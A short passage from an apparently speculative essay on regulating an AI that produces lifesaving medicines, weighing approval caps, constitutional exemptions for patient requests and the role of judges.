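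The AI would still influence these reviews, because people would need it to tell them what was waiting. If it had 300 lifesaving medicines ready, a cap that allowed only 96 in twelve years would be far too strict. The constitution could exempt medicines that patients request for themselves, provided that later laws could repair the effects on everyone else. Judges rather than the AI would have to decide which medicines qualified, and the 88-year-old woman might die before they reached her case.
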